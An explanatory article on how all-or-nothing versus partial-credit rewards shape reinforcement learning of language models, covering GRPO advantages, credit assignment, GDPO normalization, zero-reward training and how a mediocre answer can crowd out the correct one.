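# All-or-nothing versus partial-credit grading of multi-part outputs in reinforcement learning

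## What does it mean to grade a multi-part answer as a whole or part by part?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a grader gives it a numerical score called the reward, and a training program adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. Developers use this method to make language models, which write text one small unit (a token) at a time, better at programming, mathematics, following instructions and using software tools.

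In reinforcement learning, many outputs have several parts that can each be right or wrong. A program has to pass a set of tests. A reply may have to stay under a word limit, use plain language and mention a particular fact. A record drawn from an invoice has a date, a supplier and a total. All-or-nothing grading gives zero reward if any part fails, while partial-credit grading still gives the output more than the minimum if other parts pass.

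### The training loop

Training starts from a prompt, such as a programming problem, and the current model writes several answers to it. Researchers call the model the policy, because they treat it as a probability distribution over possible outputs, and they call each sampled answer a rollout. A verifier then checks every rollout. *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a study of instruction following, uses short programs to check requirements such as length and format, and a second language model, known as a judge, to check requirements such as style and coherence. A formula then converts the verdicts into a reward.

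A reward of 0.6 means little by itself. It is a good result if the other answers to the same prompt earned 0.2 and a poor one if they earned 0.9. Training methods therefore measure each reward against a baseline, and the distance from the baseline is the advantage. An older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from an additional model, typically about as large as the policy, that learns to predict rewards. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which uses the average reward of the rollouts themselves. For a group of *G* rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout *i* is

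$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes the tokens of that rollout more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. The larger the advantage, in either direction, the stronger the effect. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the policy. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers per question, and later work often uses 16.

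Adding the same amount to every reward in a group, or doubling them all, doesn't change the advantages, because the subtraction and division cancel it out. A grading rule therefore affects the advantages only by changing the order of the rollouts or the relative sizes of the gaps between their rewards. As *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out, a group whose rollouts all earn the same score contributes nothing to the update, "however many of those rollouts were wrong".

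### From verdicts to a reward

The formula that turns the verdicts on the parts into one reward is the aggregation rule. Suppose an output has *n* parts, and let $c_j$ be 1 if part *j* passes and 0 if it fails. The all-or-nothing reward, which researchers also call binary or conjunctive, is the product of the verdicts:

$$R_{\text{all}} = c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_n$$

A single zero makes the whole product zero. The fractional reward, the simplest kind of partial credit, is their average:

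$$R_{\text{frac}} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}{n}$$

Zhang and colleagues write both rules in this form for replies with several constraints. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) trains on the fractional rule, also for instructions with several constraints. For programs, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, define a binary reward for passing every test and a pass-rate reward equal to the share of tests passed. Developers can also weight the parts unequally, as Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, do with rubrics, which are lists of separately checkable criteria for one prompt. Gunjal and colleagues note that ordinary pass/fail training is the special case of a rubric with one criterion. With one criterion, the two formulas give the same reward, so a designer has to choose between them only after dividing the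 task into parts.

All-or-nothing and partial-credit grading were both used to measure performance before they became common as rewards. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, reported both the share of tests that a model's programs passed and the share of problems on which a program passed every test. On introductory problems, GPT-Neo passed 14.68% of the tests and solved 3.90% of the problems. Later the same year, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) excluded the share of tests and reported only complete solutions. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) reported both "prompt-level accuracy" (the share of prompts in which every instruction was followed) and "instruction-level accuracy" (the share of single instructions followed). Zhang and colleagues, however, use "instruction-level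 accuracy" for the all-or-nothing rule. The choice of rule matters more for a reward than for an evaluation, because a reward changes the model, while an evaluation can report both scores.

For example, suppose a patient asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with a blood thinner. The reply should (1) greet the patient, (2) stay under 150 words, (3) use plain language, (4) offer further help and (5) warn about the risk of bleeding, which is the critical requirement. Output A meets all five. Output B is polished and meets the first four but omits the warning. Output C greets the patient and gives the warning, but it is too long, uses jargon and doesn't offer further help. If these three outputs form a GRPO group, the formulas give the following rewards and advantages.

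| Output | Requirements met | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage | Fractional reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | +1.41 | 1.0 | +1.07 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | −0.71 | 0.8 | +0.27 |
| C | 1, 5 | 0 | −0.71 | 0.4 | −1.34 |

The all-or-nothing rule treats B and C as equally bad, which discards a real difference between them but pushes the policy away from a reply that could hurt someone. The fractional rule ranks all three outputs and puts B above the group's average, so training makes the reply without the warning *more* likely and pushes C, which contains the warning, down the most. This happens partly because the rule gives a greeting and a safety warning equal weight. A weight above 3 on the fifth requirement, with 1 on each of the others, would put C ahead of B. It also happens partly because training compares B with the rest of its group. If every other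 rollout were as good as A, B's score of 0.8 would be below the average, and training would make B less likely.

The two rules also differ in how much information they keep from the verifier. Five pass/fail verdicts can form 32 different patterns, which the fractional rule reduces to six possible rewards and the all-or-nothing rule to two. Under the fractional rule, a reply that gave the warning and omitted only the greeting would earn 0.8, the same as B. Zhang and colleagues call this "reward ambiguity". Two outputs with the same score can fail in quite different ways, so the failed requirement can't be identified from the score.

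### Where in the output the credit lands

Even if a reward has enough possible values to separate every pattern of failure, the optimizer receives only one number, with no separate signal for each criterion. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) works out this extreme case. With suitably unequal weights, every pattern of verdicts gets its own total, so five pass-or-fail criteria can yield 32 distinct rewards. Someone still has to decide which tokens the reward will affect, and that choice is separate from the aggregation rule. Researchers call the general problem credit assignment, which means working out which parts of an output earned or lost the reward and changing the model accordingly.

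Basic GRPO, as described in *DeepSeekMath*, gives every token in an output the same advantage when the reward is for the finished output. If B has an advantage of +0.27, that value applies to the greeting, the plain wording and the sentence that wrongly reassures the patient.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) show in *CoCA* that, because the fractional reward is a sum, its difference from the group's average splits exactly into one contribution per requirement. Each contribution is the requirement's share of the total weight, multiplied by the difference between this rollout's verdict and the group's average verdict. (They leave out the division by the standard deviation, as some versions of GRPO do.) For B, the greeting contributes nothing, because all three outputs have one. Requirements 2, 3 and 4 contribute about +0.067 each, and the missing warning contributes −0.133, for a total of +0.067.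 The separate contributions indicate that B should change its treatment of the bleeding risk, but adding them together removes that information. In other groups the contributions can cancel completely, so an output with clear strengths and faults produces no update.

A product cannot be split into separate contributions from each requirement in the same way. When B gets a zero under the all-or-nothing rule, the formula does not assign each of the five requirements a share of the loss. A developer who wants to assign that zero to a particular passage has to go back to the verdicts.

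Zhu and colleagues propose a method that keeps the contributions separate and sends each one mainly to the tokens it seems to concern. To find those tokens, they give the model the text of one criterion and measure how much this changes its next-token predictions at each position in the finished output. Positions with a large change receive a larger share of that criterion's credit, while its average credit per token stays the same. Trained this way on medical and scientific questions, Qwen3-8B scored on average 4.2% higher than with standard rubric training. Both methods use the same verdicts and weighted sum, so the gain is evidence that the placement of credit matters separately from aggregation. But the change in predictions is only a proxy for relevance. A token whose probability shifts when the model is given a criterion may not have caused the failure, and an omission like B's doesn't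 correspond to any token in the output.

Uniform placement works less well as outputs get longer. Zhang (2026), in the credit-assignment survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, observes that giving every token the same advantage works tolerably for answers of around 500 tokens. An answer to a hard competition math problem can exceed 30,000 tokens. In one software-engineering setup, agents (models that act over many turns by calling tools) averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If such an agent makes one bad tool call at turn 3 and the task fails, dozens of correct later actions receive the same penalty as the mistake.

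Developers can assign credit to the whole task, a turn, a segment of text or a single token. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) divides the problem for agents into how much credit an action deserves and how to spread that credit over the action's tokens. *DRACO* (2026) assigns credit to steps. Its judge cites the steps that support each verdict, and the training program redistributes the rollout's advantage among them without reversing its sign. If the rollout did worse than average, no step in it gets positive credit, however good the step was. A method can therefore assign credit to individual steps while the grade for the whole rollout determines whether that credit is positive or negative. Process rewards, which grade individual steps on the way to the output, change both what the verifier checks and where the credit goes.

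### What the parts are worth separately

Whether 0.8 is a fair reward for B depends on what a reply is worth without its warning. In some tasks the goal is additive, meaning each part has value on its own. If a model extracts ten fields from an invoice and gets the supplier's telephone number wrong, the other nine are still usable, and a reward of 0.9 describes the result reasonably well.

In other tasks, the parts are worth little or nothing unless all of them are correct. A payroll program that handles every case except overtime will pass most of its tests, but a company cannot use it. Passing 19 of 20 tests therefore does not make a program 95% correct. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real faults in public software projects, grades each repair as a whole. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains, a repair passes only if it fixes the failing tests and breaks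 none of the tests that passed before. Even passing every test does not guarantee that a program is correct, because tests cover only a sample of what it must do. When Hendrycks and colleagues checked by hand 12 programs that had passed problems with just two tests each, 8 were wrong.

A developer may want to reward partial success during training even when only complete success counts. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) treats the true reward for instruction following and code as 1 for a fully correct output and 0 for anything else. On this view, giving 0.5 to an output that satisfies one of two constraints is deliberately inaccurate. It makes the training reward a proxy for the true goal, and the only good reason to use it is that it gets the model to complete success sooner or more often. In the argument about invoices, by contrast, partial credit is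 accurate, and an all-or-nothing reward is the proxy that needs defending. Much of the disagreement about the two kinds of grading is easier to follow once it is clear whether someone is arguing that half an answer is useful to users or that rewarding half an answer leads to whole ones, a claim about training that experiments can test.

Professional examinations have the same division. Specialists in testing call a rule compensatory if a high mark in one component can make up for a low mark in another, and conjunctive if the candidate must pass every component. Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, studied a group of medical subjects at Heidelberg in which students had to pass two written papers and a practical examination separately. They think the content often justifies such a requirement, for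 instance when one component covers theory and another practical skill. One participant interviewed for *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* worried that letting good work in one component offset poor work in another could put candidates on the wrong side of the pass mark. B's greeting and plain language offset its missing warning in the same way.

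Many real tasks mix the two kinds of goal. Anthropic, an AI company, advises developers who evaluate agents to build in partial credit for tasks with several components. Its example is a customer-support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund, which is better than an agent that fails immediately. Partial credit seems right in that case, but it would be much less convincing if the agent had paid the refund without checking the customer's identity, even though it would have completed the same number of steps. The rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues partly account for such differences by labelling criteria as essential, important, optional or pitfalls. Designers can go further and let one critical failure cancel all other credit.

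The same output format can serve either kind of goal. A record with a payee, an account number and an amount is additive for an archive, where a correct name is useful even if the account number is wrong. The same record is conjunctive for a bank about to send the money, because every field must be correct.

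## How does the choice of grade change what the model can learn from?

GRPO trains a model by comparing rollouts for the same prompt, so an all-or-nothing grade helps only if some rollouts pass and others fail. How often that happens depends on the number of parts, the model's chance of getting each one right, and whether the parts tend to fail together. This limit applies even when there is a good reason to grade the output as a whole, as when a bank needs every field of a payment record to be correct.

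### How quickly full passes become rare

If the parts pass or fail independently, the chance *P* of a full pass is the product of their separate chances:

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

If a model has an independent one-half chance of getting each of five parts right, it gets all five right 1 time in 32, or about 3% of the time. A group of 16 rollouts then contains at least one full pass with probability $1 - (31/32)^{16}$, which is about 40%. In the other 60% of groups, all-or-nothing grading gives every rollout zero. With ten such parts, the chance of a full pass drops to 1 in 1,024, and only about 1.6% of groups contain one. A developer would have to sample a prompt about 700 times for an even chance of at least one full pass.

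The outlook changes quickly as the model improves on the parts. This table gives the share of 16-rollout groups that contain at least one full pass:

| Chance on each part | 5 parts | 10 parts | 20 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 1.6% | under 0.01% |
| 0.7 | 95% | 37% | 1.3% |
| 0.9 | over 99% | over 99% | 87% |

All-or-nothing grading becomes usable well before the model is reliable. If the model gets each part right with probability 0.7, a ten-part output passes only 2.8% of the time, but more than a third of the groups of sampled outputs contain a pass.

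In practice, the parts of an output are not fully independent, but they can come close. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models prompts with one to twelve constraints and checked every constraint with a program. With eight constraints, the models met a given constraint about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. The average correlation between failures was 0.067, where 0 means no relation and 1 means two constraints always fail together. The main exceptions were pairs of constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, failing to spell out a word with the first letters of the sentences and failing to write an exact number of sentences had a correlation of 0.50, because a reply with the wrong number of sentences tends to fail both.

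Raising the average of 0.41 to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%, far below the measured full-pass rate of 5.7%. Part of the gap comes from pooling very different models. GPT-5.5 met 80% of its constraints, and Kimi K2.6 met about 16%. A strong model that often passes and a weak one that never does average a higher full-pass rate than one model of middling skill. The product rule holds for one model on one prompt, so a developer who applies it to the average for a whole training set will get the wrong answer.

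Adding a part also tends to make the other parts harder. In Vasileva's data, each extra constraint lowered the pass rate on individual constraints to about 92% of its previous level. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports a similar decline for writing instructions. Each row of the table holds the chance of passing each part fixed, so full passes become rare faster than the table shows.

Correlation between parts can change these numbers greatly. Suppose a model picks a good plan half the time and then passes each of five parts with probability 0.9, and otherwise picks a bad plan and passes each with probability 0.1. Each part still passes half the time overall, but the chance of a full pass is now about 30% instead of 3%, and nearly every group of 16 contains one. Program tests often behave somewhat like this, since a syntax error makes all of them fail at once. Parts that compete have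 the opposite effect. If a model can't fit the necessary detail into 150 words, it may often include the detail and often stay within the limit, but never do both in the same output.

### Groups in which every rollout gets the same reward

A group of identical rewards adds nothing to the update, whether all the rollouts fail or all of them pass. For a prompt with full-pass chance *P* and a group of *G* rollouts, Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, gives the probability of such a group as

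$$P^G + (1-P)^G$$

The model may still change a little when the advantages vanish, because many training programs include a KL penalty, which holds the model close to its starting version. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on 190 mathematics problems that a model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. The advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the updates.

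Groups in which every rollout gets the same reward are common under all-or-nothing grading. Koyluoglu had the small model Qwen3-1.7B answer each of 37,970 mathematics problems eight times. It never solved 34.3% of them and always solved 17.1%, so just over half gave identical rewards. On programming problems, where a program had to pass every test, 68% gave identical rewards. The share was only 1.1% on a financial research task that a judge graded by the fraction of rubric criteria met, but that task used a different and much larger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the grading rule. Arithmetic also suggests that partial credit makes identical rewards rarer. If an output has five independent parts and the model gets each right half the time, 16 rollouts will almost never all get the same fractional reward.

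Sampling more rollouts reduces the share of groups with identical grades, but it takes a lot of compute. In Koyluoglu's mathematics runs, that share fell from 62% with four rollouts per prompt to 48% with eight, 37% with 16 and 31% with 32. Most of the remaining identical groups came from prompts that the model almost never or almost always solved. Vasileva saw the same pattern when three models had five attempts at each prompt. The extra attempts raised the full-pass rate by at most 22 to 24 points, while independent attempts with the same average success rate would have raised it by more than 50.

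Koyluoglu's results show that a group with varied rewards isn't automatically useful, so partial credit isn't necessarily better just because it leaves few groups with identical rewards. He tested a method that predicts which prompts will give mixed rewards and trains mostly on those. Across ten ways of dividing the rollouts among prompts, it removed between 55% and 96% of the identical groups, but the share removed had no correlation with the gain in accuracy. Compared with random prompts, accuracy was 1.4 points lower at a setting that removed 55% of the identical groups and 2.1 points higher at one that removed 57%. These runs changed the choice of prompts but not the reward, so they are only indirect evidence about partial credit.

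GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can magnify small errors in partial-credit grades. Two rollouts with rewards of 0.60 and 0.62 receive the same advantages as two rollouts with rewards of 0 and 1. If the difference of 0.02 comes from a judge's mistake, that mistake affects training as much as a real difference between failure and success would. All-or-nothing grades can also be wrong, but they don't produce small differences for the division to magnify.

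Correlation between parts also changes the size of the advantages under partial credit. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that the variance of a summed reward equals the sum of all the covariances between its parts, including each part's own variance. (A covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together.) Parts that pass and fail together spread the totals out, which increases the standard deviation GRPO divides by. If five parts each pass half the time and are independent, an output that passes four has an advantage of about +1.34 in a large group. The same output gets about +0.71 in the example with good and bad plans, where many outputs score close to 0 or 1.

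### What one more correct part is worth

Suppose training could raise the chance of one part slightly and leave the others alone. Under a weighted sum, the average reward is $w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + \dots + w_np_n$, so the value of improving part *i* is its weight:

$$\frac{\partial\, E[R]}{\partial p_i} = w_i$$

Under the fractional reward, every part has a weight of 1/*n*. With five parts, raising the success rate on any one part by one percentage point raises the average reward by 0.2 percentage points, regardless of how well the model does on the other four.

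Under all-or-nothing grading with independent parts, the average reward is the chance of a full pass. The value of improving part *i* is then the product of the other parts' chances:

$$\frac{\partial\, E[R]}{\partial p_i} = \prod_{j \neq i} p_j$$

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses the same formula for groups of medical criteria that must all be met. In a group of five, if the other four each have a 0.1 chance of success, raising the fifth's chance by one percentage point adds only 0.0001 percentage points to the expected all-or-nothing reward, because at least one of the others nearly always fails. If the other four are at 0.9, it adds about 0.66 points, more than three times what it adds under the fractional reward. The two rules increase the expected reward equally when the other four are at about 0.67.

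All-or-nothing grading also rewards improvement most on the weakest part. In the ibuprofen example, if a model meets each of the four minor requirements 90% of the time but warns about bleeding only 30% of the time, one more percentage point on the warning raises average reward by 0.66 percentage points, while one more on the greeting raises it by 0.22. The rule favors the warning because the model misses it most often, so no one has to decide that it is important. The fractional reward rises by 0.2 percentage points in either case, so it gives the model as much incentive to perfect its greeting as to warn about bleeding more often.

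GRPO reduces the early disadvantage of all-or-nothing grading because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is small when successes are rare. With ten independent parts that each pass half the time, improving one part raises the expected fractional reward about 51 times as much as the expected all-or-nothing reward. In a very large group, the division reduces that ratio to about 10. A group of 16 will usually contain no full pass, so all its all-or-nothing rewards will be zero and the division won't help.

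These formulas assume that a model can improve each part separately. But a language model uses the same parameters for all the parts, so training on one can help or harm its performance on another. The formulas describe which behavior is rewarded, but that only partly determines how the model changes.

### Following the credit through one update

Basic GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage, so both grading rules assign some credit to the wrong tokens, but in opposite ways.

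Under all-or-nothing grading, training makes the correct parts of failed outputs less likely. If an output has five independent parts, each with a one-half chance of being correct, then 31 equally likely combinations of right and wrong parts fail. Any given part is correct in 15 of those 31, so almost half the time that training discourages a failed output's version of that part, that version was correct.

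All-or-nothing grading penalizes the correct parts of failed outputs, but any full passes in the group offset this. In a group of 16 outputs with one full pass, the passing output gets an advantage of +3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26. For any one part, correct versions receive +3.87 from the pass and about −1.87 in total from the failed outputs, for a net of about +2.0. Wrong versions receive about −2.0. The update therefore points in the right direction on average, but all the positive credit comes from one output, so any irrelevant wording in it is reinforced too.

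The fractional reward has the opposite problem, because it reinforces the wrong parts of above-average outputs. When an output passes four of five parts, all of its text gets an advantage of about +1.34, including the part that failed. An output with a given part wrong still scores above average 31% of the time, and training then makes that mistake more likely. On average the direction is again correct, with about +0.45 for each correct version of the part and −0.45 for each wrong one. Fractional grading improves on all-or-nothing grading by providing this signal in nearly every group.

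However, the averaging only works if getting one part right doesn't make others fail. Suppose including the warning about bleeding makes a reply longer and more technical, so that the chances of meeting the word limit and of using plain language each fall by 60 percentage points. A reply with the warning meets one more requirement but loses 1.2 others on average. The fractional reward will then teach the model to leave the warning out, and more rollouts will only make this more certain. All-or-nothing grading never rewards leaving it out, because every reply without the warning gets zero. This is one way partial credit might leave a model stuck on half-correct outputs.

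### When the model never succeeds

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) uses a simple search problem to study what a developer should do when no rollout ever passes. The model sees a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph, in which ten paths of ten nodes lead out from a central point. It must write out the path from the center to a given endpoint. The reward is 1 if the whole path is correct and 0 otherwise. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never produced a fully correct path.

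They tried four training methods:

- Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, served as the ordinary baseline.
- VinePPO aims at better credit assignment. It samples several continuations from before and after each reasoning step, and credits the step if the later ones succeed more often.
- Progress Rewards makes the reward denser in a similar way, but a different model, called the prover, writes the continuations.
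- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning aims at diversity. It trains the model to get at least one of several attempts right, in the hope that it will try more varied answers.

All four methods ended with a success rate of zero. VinePPO and Progress Rewards failed at first for the same reason as the baseline. Their dense rewards credit a step for raising the chance of final success, and if every continuation fails, no step raises that chance or earns credit.

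Prakash and Buvanesh then gave Progress Rewards better provers, one with about 65% accuracy on the hard task and one with about 85%. Between 50% and 60% of the steps had a non-zero advantage, but the model still didn't learn, and its answers often broke down into repeated words or characters. They suspect that the provers' behavior was too different from the model's for the credit to be useful. Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning also led to repetitive text, because it puts very large weights on failed samples when failure is almost certain. A stronger KL penalty stopped the repetition but didn't produce any successes.

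To check that the reimplemented methods worked, they were tested on a graph with three paths of three nodes, which the untrained model solved about 20% of the time. All four methods learned that task, and VinePPO needed fewer steps than the baseline. So these methods can speed up learning once the model has some successes, but none of them produced a first success.

Plain Dr. GRPO learned the hard task with the same all-or-nothing reward when half of the training data consisted of easier graphs with five paths of five nodes. Other easy graphs taught the model strategies that didn't help on the larger graph. It learned to explore just two branches before answering when the graphs had two paths of five nodes, and to look up the answer directly in the list of connections when they had five paths of two nodes. Mixing all the easier versions with the hard one also worked, so developers don't have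 to guess the right difficulty in advance.

It would be a mistake to read this study as evidence against partial credit in general. Prakash and Buvanesh never tried giving credit for each correct node. All their dense rewards came from the chance of complete success, so they went to zero along with it, while a fractional reward can be positive when no output passes. (Credit per node would have had a flaw of its own here, since the prompt already gives the first and last nodes of the path.)

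In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested partial credit on programming puzzles in a language they had invented. Before training, their model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts each. Training with an all-or-nothing reward produced no progress. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped at first, but progress leveled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. Training succeeded when they used the share of tests passed as a warm-up reward and then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. The full-pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly, and the final model solved nearly all the test puzzles.

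The earlier arithmetic helps explain that long wait. Sun and colleagues sampled 768 programs per training step. A full-pass rate of 0.01% gives about one success every 13 steps, while a rate of 0.5% gives about four per step, which is enough for an all-or-nothing reward to begin to work. The warm-up therefore only had to make lucky successes much more common, without teaching the model to solve the puzzles.

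Warm-up doesn't always work. On a harder family of puzzles, the share of tests passed rose a little and then leveled off, and no program passed them all. Sun and colleagues also found that practice on one related family of puzzles carried over to the target family, while practice on another of similar difficulty did not, much as with the easier graphs. Both studies used small models and artificial tasks. Both found that an all-or-nothing reward can train a model to near-perfect performance on a task it could never do before, if something else gets it to the first few successes.

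### Different results, same advantage

Partial credit keeps more of the verifier's information than an all-or-nothing grade, but GRPO can still discard some of it when it converts rewards into advantages. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, illustrate this with a minimal example of two rollouts and two pass/fail rewards, which GRPO adds together to give each rollout a total of 0, 1 or 2. The advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 whether the two totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. (The values aren't −1 and +1 because Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation.) So if the other rollout scores 0, an output that earns both rewards gets the same advantage as one that earns only one.

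Their remedy is to normalize each reward separately within the group and then add up the results. They call the method group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, or GDPO. A last step rescales the advantages across the whole training batch, so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. Before that step, the three cases look like this, with an all-or-nothing reward added for comparison:

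| Totals of the two rollouts | GRPO on the sum | All-or-nothing | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | 0, 0 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

GDPO makes the largest update when one output does everything and the other does nothing. All-or-nothing grading produces no update from the pair in which neither output fully succeeds, and the same update from the other two pairs. It therefore preserves one distinction that GRPO loses when it uses the summed reward, between half an answer and a whole one, but the model learns nothing from half an answer.

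With only two rollouts, any two different totals become −0.71 and +0.71, so this example shows the problem at its worst. Larger groups preserve the relative sizes of the gaps between totals, but they still lose the information about which requirements an output met. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that GRPO on a sum gives the same advantage to any two outputs in the same group that have equal totals.

GDPO recovers only some of this. Liu and colleagues give an example of three rollouts, where the first two pass only the first requirement and the third passes only the second, and write that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages. It does for each requirement separately, but the two sets of advantages are exact opposites, so they cancel when GDPO adds them with equal weights. GDPO also makes no real difference to the three replies about ibuprofen. Exactly one of the three fails each requirement on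 which they differ, so those requirements all have the same standard deviation, and GDPO only changes the scale of the advantages. The reply without the warning still comes out above average.

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that GDPO still weights the rewards implicitly, and that conflicting rewards can still interfere with each other. The weights can be odd, because normalization heavily penalizes a reply that fails a requirement nearly every other reply meets. Suppose 15 of 16 replies greet the patient and eight give the warning. A reply that omits only the greeting gets −3.87 for the greeting and +1 for the warning, while one that omits only the warning gets +0.26 and −1. The fractional reward would score the two replies equally, whereas GDPO penalizes the missing greeting much more than the missing warning.

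In Liu and colleagues' experiments, GDPO did somewhat better than GRPO overall. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Averaged over five runs, the 1.5B model's accuracy was 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO, and its rate of correct formatting rose from 76.3% to 80.7%. The 3B model improved less, from 39.2% to 40.9% in accuracy and from 81.6% to 82.2% in formatting. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation also keeps totals of 1 and 2 distinct, but the 1.5B model trained that way never learned the format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so some of GDPO's benefit may come from putting the two on the same scale.

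In mathematics, the rewards were for a correct answer and for staying under 4,000 tokens. On problems from the AIME, a difficult American competition, accuracy was higher with GDPO for all three models:

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

Both methods made the models' answers much shorter but less accurate on these problems than before training. Models trained with GDPO lost less accuracy and exceeded the length limit less often. On the four easier sets of problems, GDPO did better on every set with the 1.5B model, but results for the two larger models were mixed, and the methods mostly differed by about a point or less.

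For code, the 7B model was trained on the share of tests passed plus a reward for short answers, which it could earn only if every test passed. GDPO raised the average share of tests passed on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.3 points. With a third reward for programs that run without errors, that lead almost disappeared, although GDPO still produced fewer errors and fewer overlong answers. The reported results give the share of tests passed, not the share of problems fully solved, so they don't show whether GDPO produces more complete solutions. None of these experiments compared GDPO with a single all-or-nothing reward.

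A comparison by another group found a smaller difference between GDPO and GRPO. Hu and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on seven rewards, including one for passing every test, and measured how many problems the models fully solved on four benchmarks. GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 points of each other on average at the three smaller sizes, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead at 7B. Hu and colleagues were promoting their own method, which beat both, so they had little reason to tune GDPO carefully. But the small difference fits the arithmetic, because normalizing each requirement separately only matters when scores on some requirements vary much more than scores on others within a group.

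GDPO also doesn't change how credit is assigned within an output. *MemCalib* (2026) notes that both methods apply the same advantage to every token of a response. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) describes a related problem in long conversations, where GDPO combines the rewards for individual turns into one total before normalizing, so good and bad turns in the same conversation get the same credit.

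## Can partial credit leave a model stuck on half-correct answers?

With a fractional reward, the model can learn from nearly every group of rollouts, but it may only learn to write half-correct answers more reliably. The ibuprofen example showed that this can happen when meeting one requirement makes others harder to meet. Shang and colleagues proved that a model can also get stuck when the fully correct answer earns the highest reward, simply because half-correct answers are much more common at the start.

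### How a common answer crowds out a better one

The proof uses a simplified policy that gives every possible output a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so raising one output's score takes probability away from all the others. If the outputs have nothing in common, training changes the score $z_y$ of an output *y* at this speed:

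$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y) \times (r(y) - V)$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the output's current probability, $r(y)$ is its reward and *V* is the policy's average reward, so $r(y) - V$ is its advantage. An output's score can therefore rise quickly because it has a high reward or because it is already likely.

Shang and colleagues simulated a policy with five outputs. One is correct and earns 1, one is mediocre and earns 0.8, and three are bad and earn −1. In the hardest case, the average reward at the start works out to exactly 0, and the formula gives these speeds:

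| Output | Starting probability | Reward | Advantage | Speed of its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.05 | 1 | +1.0 | +0.05 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.8 | +0.8 | +0.40 |
| Each bad output | 0.15 | −1 | −1.0 | −0.15 |

The correct output has the largest advantage, but the mediocre one is ten times as common, so the mediocre output's score rises eight times as fast. An output becomes more likely only if its score rises faster than the average across all outputs, weighted by probability. That average rate is 0.135, compared with 0.05 for the correct output, so the correct output becomes less likely even though training is raising its score.

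The update shrinks as the policy comes to favor the mediocre output. Suppose that output now has a 99.9% chance and the correct one has 0.1%. The average reward is about 0.8, so the mediocre output has almost no advantage. The correct output still has an advantage of 0.2, but its probability is only 0.001, so its score rises at a rate of 0.0002, 250 times more slowly than at the start. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026) calls this "self-trapping". A softmax policy trained this way eventually reaches the best output, but it can take exponentially long to stop favoring a worse one, even when the gradients are exact.

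Giving the mediocre output −1 instead of 0.8 removes the problem. The average reward at the start falls to −0.9, the correct output's advantage rises to 1.9, and its probability grows from the first step. In the simulations, the policy moved straight to the correct output. This saved more time when the correct output started at a probability of 5% than at 10% or 15%. Shang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they estimated the gradient from sampled outputs.

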